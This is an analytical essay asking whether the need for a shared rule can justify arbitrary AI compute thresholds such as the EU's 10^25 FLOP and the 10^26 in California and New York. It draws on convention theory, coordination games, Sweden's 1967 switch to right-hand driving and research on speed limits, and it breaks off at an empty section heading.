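# Can coordination value alone justify an arbitrary regulatory threshold?

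## Compute thresholds and the comparison with traffic rules

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a law. A developer who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more operations than that takes on duties that other developers do not have, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. No principle yields either figure exactly, and critics call the figures arbitrary, though not always for that reason.

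Defenders of compute thresholds often concede that the number is arbitrary and compare it with a traffic rule. Driving on the left is no better in itself than driving on the right, and nobody thinks a country wrongs its drivers by picking one, because what matters is that they all keep to the same side. A rule's coordination value is the benefit that comes from everyone following the same rule, whatever its content. These defenders hold that coordination value is enough to justify a number like 10^25. The comparison combines several claims, some of which are much easier to believe about roads than about AI models.

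### What the line measures

A threshold is a value on a continuous scale, such as speed, income or blood alcohol, at which legal duties begin or change. For a compute threshold, the scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A modern model consists largely of numerical weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's outputs better fit a large body of data. These adjustments are made by adding and multiplying numbers. Each addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), after the format in which computers store the numbers.

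A compute threshold is set in total operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second, the usual measure of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, operations per second would be the car's speed, and a compute threshold would be closer to a mileage limit than to a speed limit. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second without a pause would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

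Legislators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and the danger that may come with it. How well the proxy works is a large question, but the reasons for choosing it are clear. More training compute tends to improve performance, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Training runs above a high threshold also cost millions of dollars, so the rule does not affect small companies and university groups. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

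Two laws could set the same numerical threshold for training compute and still cover different models, because they could count compute differently. When the article appeared, there was no agreed standard for measuring it. Published estimates usually covered only the final run of pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU counts the compute used for everything a developer does to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and producing synthetic data.

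### The numbers now in law

The EU's compute threshold is in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the broad class that includes OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The Council and Parliament added this chapter after the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong to the class with systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide, on other evidence, that a model that falls below the threshold belongs in that class, which makes the threshold less rigid than a definition would be. It can also amend the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

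The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems. The amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force. Providers whose models cross it now risk fines, because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

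The enacted text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count toward the total. Anyone who deploys such a model must publish a transparency report, and developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

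The first version of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) paired 10^26 operations with a test of $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost verbatim, along with its revenue test.

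All of these came after Executive Order 14110, which set the first compute threshold in any legal instrument. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office.

| Instrument | Line | What crossing it does | Status in late 2026 | How the number can change | Text or account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence systemic risk | In force | Delegated act of the Commission | European Commission |
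| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Model becomes a "frontier model"; its developer owes transparency duties | Enacted September 2025 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yearly official report from 2028 may recommend updates | New York State Senate |
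| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in 2025 | No longer applies | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |

The compute threshold of 10^26 has stayed the same while the dollar tests used alongside it have changed. It appears in the executive order and in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis, shows that the bill added a cost test of $100 million. Both state laws then kept 10^26 but used different dollar tests. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, the committee analysis of the later bill, records that lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, so the dollar figure was negotiable while the compute threshold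 apparently was not.

### What critics mean by "arbitrary"

A 2024 Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, collected complaints about compute thresholds while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision. The report mistakenly gave the thresholds in operations per second, when they count total operations. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked of the 10^26 threshold, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, said there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, replied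 that 10^26 clearly excluded many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm.

The traffic comparison comes from Arnold and Bernardo (2025), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2025. They grant that there is something "inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. They point out that most characteristics vary continuously, so there is seldom a change of kind at "some talismanic number", and that governments set limits regardless in every other field. A 65 mph limit is no less arbitrary than a compute threshold of 10^25.

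The comparison with speed limits is a good answer to the complaint that the exact number is arbitrary, but it doesn't address the other complaints in the Associated Press report. Hooker would object just as much to a threshold of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because she doubts that counting operations tracks risk at all. A legislator who shared her doubt might instead count users or use models' results on tests of dangerous skills. The equivalent complaint about roads would be that speed is the wrong thing to limit, and comparing 65 with 66 wouldn't answer it.

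Other people accept compute as the measure but object to the rough range, asking why the threshold should be around 10^25 rather than 10^23 or 10^27. Legislators had reasons for the range they chose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that 10^25 was about the scale of the largest models when the EU settled on it, and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fell above the threshold. Those who proposed 10^26 or 10^27 wanted to cover only models beyond those already deployed; 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4. The article counts over 200 models at 10^23 and judges a threshold that low unwarranted because the smaller general-purpose models had posed no extreme risks. The choice of exponent determined whether a law applied to anything yet in 2024, when the European threshold covered some systems in operation and the Californian one covered no publicly available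 model.

A tenfold difference in the threshold is therefore substantial, and governments have treated it that way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease burdens on local firms. By the following April, the Commission had still not committed itself, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

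The exact number still has to be chosen. According to the article's figures, the compute behind notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. At that pace, moving the line from 10^25 to 10^26 shifts it by about a year and a half of growth, and moving it to 1.2 × 10^25 shifts it by about six weeks. It is hard to think of a reason for having the rule that would also be a reason to prefer 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25, or the reverse. The roundness of 10^25 isn't such a reason, since it depends on our counting in tens. A drafter who thought in powers of two might have written 2^83, which is about 3% lower. Similarly, the 65 mph speed limit is a round number only in miles, since it converts to 104.6 km/h. A round number is useful as a focal point, an option that people converge on because it stands out to all of them, but that is a reason to pick it only once nothing more important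 is left to decide.

A rule's permissible range is the set of values that the reasons for the rule do not decide between. For the European rule, the range surely includes 1.2 × 10^25 and may include 3 × 10^25. It probably never included 10^26, because the EU wanted to cover the strongest existing models and a line at 10^26 would have missed all of them.

The word "arbitrary" is also confusing because it can describe either a number or the way officials chose it. In the sense the traffic comparison needs, a number is arbitrary if the reasons for having the rule do not single it out. Legislators could not change that by taking more care, and they are not at fault for it. A critic may instead mean that officials chose the number without reasons, never asking which models it would cover, or for bad reasons, such as to set the threshold just above a favoured company's largest model.

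A threshold can be arbitrary even if the people who set it acted properly. Suppose a committee studies the matter for a year, concludes that anything between 0.8 and 1.5 × 10^25 would serve, and picks 10^25 because people will remember it. The number is arbitrary, but the committee has done nothing wrong. If it had picked 10^25 to shield a friend, it would deserve criticism, even though the law would be identical. Real cases can be harder to classify. California's lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. That reason has little to do with where danger begins, but compromise is an ordinary part of legislating and is not corruption.

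On the evidence above, the exact value of 10^25 is arbitrary in the innocent sense, but its rough range was not arbitrary when the EU chose it. The traffic comparison can justify only innocent arbitrariness. An official who picked a speed limit to enrich a relative could not defend the choice by saying that drivers needed a common limit.

### The argument in premises

Arnold and Bernardo do not themselves appeal to coordination. Their case for thresholds is that thresholds help to keep policy proportionate and narrow, and their speed limit is there to show that governments live with inexact lines everywhere. The argument from coordination is more ambitious, because it claims a positive merit for the chosen number, namely that it is the one everybody follows. Applied to 10^25, it runs as follows:

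1. It is valuable that all concerned follow one line.
2. Within some range, no line is better than another.
3. Someone entitled to choose has chosen a line in that range.
4. So the fact that all concerned share that line justifies it.

The premise about value requires identifiable parties who would be worse off following different thresholds, even if each threshold were sensible on its own. The premise about indifference requires evidence that the dangers caught, the burdens imposed and the costs of enforcement are equal across a range that includes the chosen number. The premise about entitlement requires a legitimate authority, one with the standing to settle the question for people who would have settled it differently. The conclusion requires that the threshold be justified by the fact that others follow it, so that people would lose most of their reason to follow it if others stopped.

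The rule about which side of the road to drive on easily meets all four demands. Drivers who keep to different sides crash, left and right work equally well in a country that has yet to choose, and a legislature can settle the choice. The rule is close to a pure convention, a regularity that each person follows because the others do, and a different regularity would have worked too. If everyone else in the country moved to the right tomorrow, a driver who stayed on the left would have no defence. A speed limit fits less well, since a driver who slows down on an empty road gains some safety whether or not anyone else obeys the limit. So it matters which traffic rule a defender of the 10^25 threshold has in mind.

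There are some signs that lawmakers care about matching compute thresholds across jurisdictions. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of the state law allow. New York's amendment may ease compliance for large developers that operate in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Any part of that benefit that comes from the shared compute threshold is coordination value, because it would be just as large if both states had chosen 2 × 10^26. The European threshold is still 10^25, a tenth of the one in both states, but a developer whose model falls between the two can comply with all three laws at once, whereas drivers who kept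 to different sides of the same road would collide.

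## When a convention justifies an arbitrary choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, explains why the rule about which side of the road to drive on doesn't have to be better than the alternative. We can also use it to check whether other rules are like this one.

### The driving-side game

Suppose Anna and Ben drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each result, first to Anna and then to Ben. Passing safely is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0.

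| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anna keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben keeps right, Anna gets 1 by keeping right and 0 by keeping left. Ben faces the same payoffs, so when both keep right, neither can gain by changing sides alone. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, with the same payoff for each of them.

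The table doesn't show which side Anna should take. She needs a belief about what Ben will do or, on a busy road, what drivers in general will do. If she expects nine in ten oncoming cars to keep right, keeping right is worth 0.9 to her and keeping left 0.1. She should keep right as long as she expects more than half of the others to do so, and her reason consists only of facts about other people.

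Although fines also seem to give people a reason to drive on the correct side whatever other drivers do, the philosopher David Lewis thought they made no important difference (*Convention*, 1969). If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, with or without a highway patrol. Fines are superfluous when they favor the side drivers already use, and the fear of a collision outweighs them when they favor the other side. This suggests a rough test for any rule that someone defends by comparing it with driving sides, which is whether people would still follow the rule without a penalty because others do. Income tax fails this test, since few people would pay it just because others did.

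### What makes a habit a convention

Lewis was mainly interested in language. People use words by convention but never met to agree on their meanings, so he wanted an account of convention that did not rely on agreement. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) states his definition in terms of a regularity R in the behaviour of people who repeatedly face the same kind of situation. R is a convention if five conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

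1. Everyone follows R. Drivers in the United States keep right. (The final version of the definition allows occasional exceptions.)
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R. A driver who rounds a blind bend on the right is relying on this.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all prefer the patterns in which nobody collides.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone follow R, provided that at least all but one do. A driver wants to keep right, and also wants the last remaining driver to keep right.
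5. Everyone would prefer that everyone follow some alternative, R′, provided that at least all but one followed R′. Nobody can follow R and R′ at once. For drivers, R′ is keeping left.

For Lewis, a convention requires people to want others to conform as well as to conform themselves. He imagines people who dress like the majority but enjoy having a differently dressed minority to sneer at. When everybody dresses alike, the situation is stable because nobody wants to change their own clothes. But Lewis does not call this a convention, because they would be glad if a few of their enemies dressed differently.

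Conventions are arbitrary in the sense that people could always have followed a different regularity instead. The traffic comparison needs a stronger sense of "arbitrary" than this. Lewis says the alternatives don't have to be equally good, only good enough that everyone would do their part if the others did. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. It would have worked almost as well for the person called, or the older of the two, to do it. The actual habit was slightly better because the original caller might still remember the number.

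The Oberlin habit was a convention even though there was a reason to prefer it, and a slightly worse habit could have been a convention too. Showing that a rule is a convention therefore can't establish the premise about indifference, because another rule might still have been better.

Some later philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman consider how likely a solution is to emerge and then persist. Cailin O'Connor, who measures arbitrariness by how likely a solution is to emerge, concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. If she is right, calling a rule conventional does very little to justify it until we know how conventional it is.

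Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's definition leaves out something essential, because it describes what people do, expect and want but doesn't say that anyone ought to follow a convention. If people in a group stand a certain distance apart when they talk, they think a newcomer should do the same, not merely that standing closer would be unusual. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against his own preferences and everyone else's, and that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both. Others will therefore tend to reproach or distrust him. Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, since rational people could in theory share a convention without ever treating it as a norm.

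Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, finds Lewis's theory partial but thinks it gives a good answer, within a limited scope, to why anyone should follow a convention. He thinks Gilbert's own account, in which members of a group jointly accept a rule, fails to answer this. His reply to Gilbert seems to me sufficient for an argument about thresholds, which requires only that "the others do it" be a good reason in the case at hand, not that every convention be binding. It is a good reason when a person wants to match the others and they want her to. It is no reason for someone who would lose nothing by acting differently and whose departure would bother nobody.

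### How people settle on one option

A driver who grows up with a settled rule learns it by watching others, but it is less obvious how people converge when no rule exists yet and several would work. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that they look for a focal point, and he tested the idea with informal questionnaires. In the most famous one, he asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that many of the respondents were Yale students, and he traced their answer to the circumstances of male students in New England in the 1950s, so a different group might well have chosen another place.

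In another of the experiments, two players with partly conflicting interests, A and B, each name one side of a coin without talking first. Matching on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, matching on tails reverses the prizes, and a mismatch pays nothing. Schelling found that 16 of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's position, although B would rather have matched on tails. Heads was also the better choice for B, because against those As it paid about $1.45 on average, while tails paid about 82 cents.

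By the same figures, practically the whole gain from coordinating went to the As. Pairing every A with every B gives the As an average of about $1.66 and the Bs about $1.25, while choosing at random would have earned each side $1.25. If everybody had chosen heads, both sides would have gained, but the As would have earned $3 each and the Bs $2.

Schelling thought that focal points also influence negotiations in which people can talk. In the 1940s, governments agreed that each would contribute 1% of its gross national product to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency. He called this the roundest conceivable number and added that the United States also preferred it. A number can be easy to agree on and still favour one of the parties, so the roundness of 10^26 doesn't make it neutral.

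### Right of way

When two cars reach a crossroads at the same time, one driver has to wait while the other goes. Suppose that, for each driver, going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10.

| | Ben waits | Ben goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Anna goes | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

There are again two stable outcomes, but each driver would rather be the one who goes first. Without a rule, they have to guess what the other will do. If the other driver goes with probability p, waiting is worth p, because it yields 1 when the other goes and 0 when the other waits. Going is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p, because it yields 2 when the other waits and −10 when they crash. These values are equal when p is 2/13, and if both drivers go with that probability, neither can do better by changing. They then both wait in about 72% of encounters and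 crash in about 2%, and the average value to each is roughly 0.15.

The drivers could do much better by using a difference between them that both can see. At a crossroads, one of the two cars is on the other's right, so a rule that the car on the right goes first always picks exactly one of them. Order of arrival also works when it is clear who arrived first. Neither difference has anything to do with who is in a greater hurry or drives better. David Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968), records that Swedish drivers had to yield to vehicles on their right from one September morning in 1967, having previously yielded to vehicles on their left. The change reversed who went first at every such crossing in the country.

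Suppose Anna is on the right and Ben expects her to go. He gets 1 by waiting and loses 10 by going, so he waits, and he doesn't need to think that Anna deserved to go first. He is also glad that she follows the rule, because if she waited too, neither would move. Over many crossings he will be on the right about half the time, so his average payoff under the rule is 1.5.

An equally clear rule could let the more expensive car go first. Drivers can usually see which car that is, and the rule would prevent the same crashes. But the owner of the cheapest car in town would wait at every crossing and get 1 each time. She still has a reason to comply, since she would lose 10 by going, and she would prefer this rule to no rule, which would give her only 0.15. But neither fact justifies choosing this rule, because priority from the right would prevent the same crashes and give her 1.5.

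The definition of a convention doesn't clearly exclude such a rule. Lewis limits coordination problems to situations where "coincidence of interest predominates", meaning that the gaps between people's payoffs in any one outcome are small compared with some of the gaps between outcomes. In the crossroads table, the largest gap within an outcome is 1 and the largest between outcomes is 12. A rule can therefore impose a small loss on the same people every day while still giving everyone a compelling reason to obey it. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the small losses add up. Losing a few seconds at each crossing hardly matters, but the same rule applied to ambulances or jobs would be a serious injustice.

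### Games that resemble coordination

Right of way is a mild example of a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which the parties want to match but prefer different ways of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who want to dine together but have different favourite restaurants. Each values eating together at their own favourite at 2, eating together at the other's at 1, and eating alone at 0. Always going to the same restaurant favours one of them, but if they toss a coin and both obey it, each averages 1.5. Priority from the right works much like the coin, because drivers can't easily arrange to be on the right more often than other people.

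In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which two academics exchange houses for a sabbatical. Each finds it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, whether or not the other cleans, but both would be better off with a shared rule of leaving the house clean. If one becomes certain that the other will clean, she has no new reason to do the same and may leave a mess anyway, whereas a driver who becomes certain that others will keep right has a decisive reason to keep right herself.

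An assurance game is a situation in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, and to defect if they do not. For example, two people moving a wardrobe are each happy to lift if the other does, but lifting alone is wasted effort. The difficulty is being confident that the others will cooperate. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to share his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who keeps whatever arrives if even one man doesn't pay. Lewis says he would keep his $10, even though every man would gain if all of them paid.

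Assurance games also differ from the driving-side game in that one of the stable outcomes is better for everybody. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if even one leaves to catch a rabbit, the hunt fails. If all of them catch rabbits, no hunter can eat better by going after a stag alone. Lewis counts even this habit of catching rabbits as a convention. Each hunter has a good reason to keep catching rabbits while the others do, but the fact that they all do it gives the group no reason to choose rabbits over stag.

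We can start to tell these situations apart by asking whether a party would comply if she were sure everyone else would. If she would still break the rule, she is in a prisoner's dilemma, and sharing the rule will not be enough. If she would comply, the next question is whether some other rule would be better for everyone, as in the stag hunt, or only for some, as with the restaurants.

### Sweden changes sides

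On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The country had about 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. Other countries had switched before, Ethiopia as recently as 1964, but Baldwin knew of none with so many vehicles. The authorities stopped traffic for five hours early that Sunday in most of the country, and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm.

The estimated cost was over 600 million kronor (about $120 million), or about 5% of what the country spent on motor transport in a year. Slightly more than half went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, whose doors would be on the wrong side after the switch, and about 40% went on roads and traffic controls. Officials' estimates had risen steeply while Sweden delayed, from about 16 million kronor in 1943 to 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. Inflation may explain some of the increase,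 but there was also far more to convert by the 1960s.

In a 1955 referendum on the change, 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. This fits the driving-side game, in which people who already match on one side gain nothing by moving together to the other. The reasons for moving came from outside the country. According to Baldwin, every other country on the European continent drove on the right by then, including Norway, which shares a long border with Sweden. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish frontier in 1955, and forecasters expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings, and officials assumed that the difference in rules was to blame.

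The better side of the road for Sweden depended on which drivers were counted. Left and right were close to equal for drivers who stayed in Sweden, but right was better for a population that included Norwegians, Danes and Germans, who already drove on the right. A legislator who says that a rule solves a coordination problem has to say whose problem it is, because the answer can change which rule is best.

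Even in Sweden, the two sides of the road were not exactly equal. Most Swedish cars had the wheel on the left, which put the driver next to the kerb. Moving to the right put the driver near the centre of the road, with a better view when overtaking but a worse view of cars passing from behind. These differences had more to do with the cars Swedes happened to own than with left and right themselves, and a country full of cars with the wheel on the right would have had the opposite experience.

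The accident figures fit the view that neither side of the road is much safer. Baldwin reports that in the first two months after the switch, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate and total accidents were about average. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*, a think tank's blog post, says that motor insurance claims fell by 40% at first because everyone drove more cautiously, and that accidents had returned to their earlier level by 1969. The evidence is rough because Sweden also lowered speed limits and rebuilt junctions when it switched. Still, if one side had been much safer, accidents should have settled at a noticeably different level.

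The accident figures don't settle whether the switch was worth its cost, though the blog post takes them as a sign that it wasn't. Officials were trying to match Sweden's neighbours, and most Swedish driving never involved a border. I think the decision was reasonable, though it relied heavily on a forecast that cross-border traffic would grow at least tenfold. If Sweden was ever going to switch, waiting would only have made it more expensive.

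Sweden may have chosen the left arbitrarily, but by 1967 its buses and road signs were designed for driving on the left and its drivers were used to it, so switching had become harder. More generally, a rule that was no better than its alternatives at the start can become worth keeping because the burden of changing it would outweigh the benefit. This doesn't show that the original choice was right, and the justification can fail once the benefit of matching others grows large enough, as it did in Sweden.

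### When being shared is reason enough

The need for a shared rule is enough to justify choosing a particular one when having the same rule matters more than which rule it is, the alternatives are about equally good, people can expect one another to comply, and the losses are small or evenly spread. The choice of which side of the road to drive on meets all these conditions in a country that has not yet chosen and has no neighbours to match. Other rules may meet only some of them, and a little algebra shows why that isn't enough.

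Let m be what a person gains by following the same rule as everyone else, and let d be the extra benefit she gets from following a better rule, whether or not anyone else does. If everyone else follows the existing rule, she gets m by following it too and d by following the better one alone, so she should comply as long as m is greater than d. Suppose m is 10 and d is 4. Then everyone has a good reason to comply with the existing rule, even though each person would be 4 better off if they all followed the better one.

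So coordination can be a good reason to comply with a rule but a poor reason to choose it. A legislature that chooses afresh can secure m with either rule, since people will match under both, so its choice should depend on d. Coordination value can settle the choice only if d is close to zero or nobody can tell which rule is better. For a threshold, that means the number must lie within the permissible range. If people have already adapted to one rule, the alternative must also be better by enough to outweigh the burden of changing.

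The same m and d determine how much compliance a person must expect before she should follow the existing rule. If she expects a share q of other people to follow it and the rest to follow the alternative, she should follow it when q is greater than 1/2 + d/(2m). When the two rules are equally good, this threshold is one-half, as in the driving-side game. When m is 10 and d is 4, it is 70%, and Lewis gives examples in which a person would need to be more than 90% confident. A law can raise that confidence by announcing which rule applies and from when. The Swedish parliament voted in 1963 to switch driving sides, which gave drivers four years' notice, so on the morning of the change they knew which side others would take.

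The algebra treats everyone alike, but real rules often affect some people more than others. Sweden paid for its switch almost entirely through a temporary tax on vehicles, set at 20 kronor for a motorcycle, 40 for a vehicle weighing up to 1,100 kg and 75 for any other, so that no small group bore the cost of a change that served drivers in general. People who suffer large losses under a rule every time may still be better off with it than with no rule, as the owner of the cheapest car was. But whoever chose the rule owes them a reason for preferring it to one that would coordinate everybody just as well, and that reason can't be that everyone follows it, because everyone would follow the other rule too.

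## Speed limits as a partly conventional number

A driver alone on the road has no reason to keep right rather than left, but she still has a reason to care how fast she goes. At twice the speed, her car needs about four times the distance to brake, and she is less likely to survive hitting a tree. In 1996, nearly 70% of the fatal crashes in the United States that police linked to speeding involved only one vehicle, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed* (1998), an expert committee's review of how American governments set and enforce speed limits.

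The committee says that speed limits have a limiting function, which is to cap speed so that crashes are rarer and less severe. It says they also have a coordinating function, which is to reduce differences in speed among cars on the same road at the same time, so that they get in each other's way less often. Only the coordinating function resembles the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The committee included the economist Charles Lave, who had argued that differences in speed were what killed people, and Schelling reviewed its draft.

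Speed limits can coordinate drivers even when neighbouring states set different ones. In June 1998 the highest limit on interstate highways was 75 mph in Nebraska and 65 mph in Iowa, which share a border. A driver going 75 mph had to slow down when she crossed into Iowa, but she didn't have to switch to the other side of the road, as a driver entering Sweden from Norway did before 1967.

### What is conventional about 50 km/h

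If a city lowered its speed limit from 50 km/h to 10 km/h, a trip of 10 km would take an hour instead of 12 minutes. If it raised the limit to 100 km/h, cars would need four times the distance to brake, on streets full of pedestrians. These are good reasons to reject 10 and 100, and they don't depend on which number anyone else follows.

Compared with a limit of 50 km/h, a limit of 47 would make a 10 km trip driven at the limit 46 seconds longer and the braking distance about 12% shorter. Unlike driving on the left or the right, the two limits have different results, but these are about equally worth having, so the fact that 50 is a focal point is enough to justify choosing it over 47.

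A single limit for all drivers is also partly conventional. An alert driver in a new car can stop safely from a higher speed than a tired driver in an old lorry, so a limit that tracked danger closely would vary from driver to driver. In 1998 California's interstate limit was 70 mph for cars and 55 for heavy trucks, while neighbouring Nevada and Arizona allowed both 75. The committee found no conclusive evidence for or against separate limits. Montana went further and left drivers to judge a safe speed for themselves.

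A simple model shows how the two functions combine. Suppose everyone else drives at speed s, and a driver chooses her speed v to minimize the sum of two terms. The first, a|v − s|, represents conflicts with other cars, since she overtakes them or they overtake her at a rate that grows with the difference in speed. The second, b(v − v\*)², represents her dislike of departing from v\*, the speed she would choose on an empty road. If the traffic is faster than v\*, slowing down from s by a small amount ε raises the first term by aε and lowers the second by about 2b(s − v\*)ε. She will therefore stay with the traffic as long as s is within a/(2b) of v\*.

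If v\* is 50, a is 10 and b is 0.5, any common speed from 40 to 60 is stable. A common speed of 100 is not, because each driver would slow down even if nobody else did. If b were zero, every common speed would be stable and the choice among them would be pure convention. If a were zero, convention would play no part in the speed drivers chose.

A stable speed can still be a poor choice, since everyone in the example would be better off at 50 than at 60. The model also leaves out the risk drivers impose on other people, which the committee considers the main reason to regulate speed. Still, it shows why evidence about the source of harm matters, because a speed limit is close to a convention if differences in speed cause most of the harm, but much less so if speed itself does.

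### Lave's case against the spread of speeds

The United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel after the oil crisis. Lave (1985), in *Speeding, coordination, and the 55 mph limit*, examined whether deaths on American roads depended on how fast people drove or on how much their speeds differed. Lave expected average speed to affect how bad crashes were, and the spread of speeds to affect how often they happened. McCarthy describes the study in detail in *Effect of Speed Limits on Speed Distributions and Highway Safety*, a survey that accompanies the committee's report.

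He used 1981 and 1982 data from the American states for six types of road, such as rural interstates and urban arterials. For each type and year, he ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor when the others stay the same. The outcome was deaths per mile travelled, and the factors were average speed, the spread of speeds, traffic citations per driver (a measure of enforcement) and access to medical care. He measured spread as the gap between the average and the 85th percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed.

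Average speed had no statistically significant effect in any of the 12 regressions, and in 10 of them faster traffic went with slightly fewer deaths. A wider spread of speeds went with significantly more deaths on rural interstates in both years. Lave concluded that police should try to reduce differences in speed, and that slow drivers were dangerous as well as fast ones. He later wrote in the University of California magazine Access that variance in speed kills people and speed itself does not.

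David Solomon's 1964 study of 10,000 drivers in crashes on rural highways found that crash risk was lowest slightly above the average speed of traffic and rose on both sides of it. In 1971 Ezra Hauer gave a possible explanation by showing mathematically that a driver on a two-lane rural road is involved in the fewest overtakings at the median speed. But Shinar's *Speed and Crashes* lists serious problems with Solomon's data. The pre-crash speeds came mostly from the drivers themselves, and the crash figures included turning vehicles while the figures for ordinary traffic did not. When later researchers removed turning vehicles from similar data, the high risk at low speeds disappeared.

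Lave's results were also weaker than his slogan suggests. McCarthy points out that neither average speed nor spread was significant in half of the regressions, those for urban interstates, urban freeways and rural collector roads. The factors explained more than half of the variation in death rates only for rural interstates. A wide spread may partly reflect poor road design, since slow vehicles hold up traffic where there is nowhere to pass. The data also came from years when the national limit was in force, so they provided little evidence of what would happen if everybody drove at 90 mph.

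### The replies of 1989

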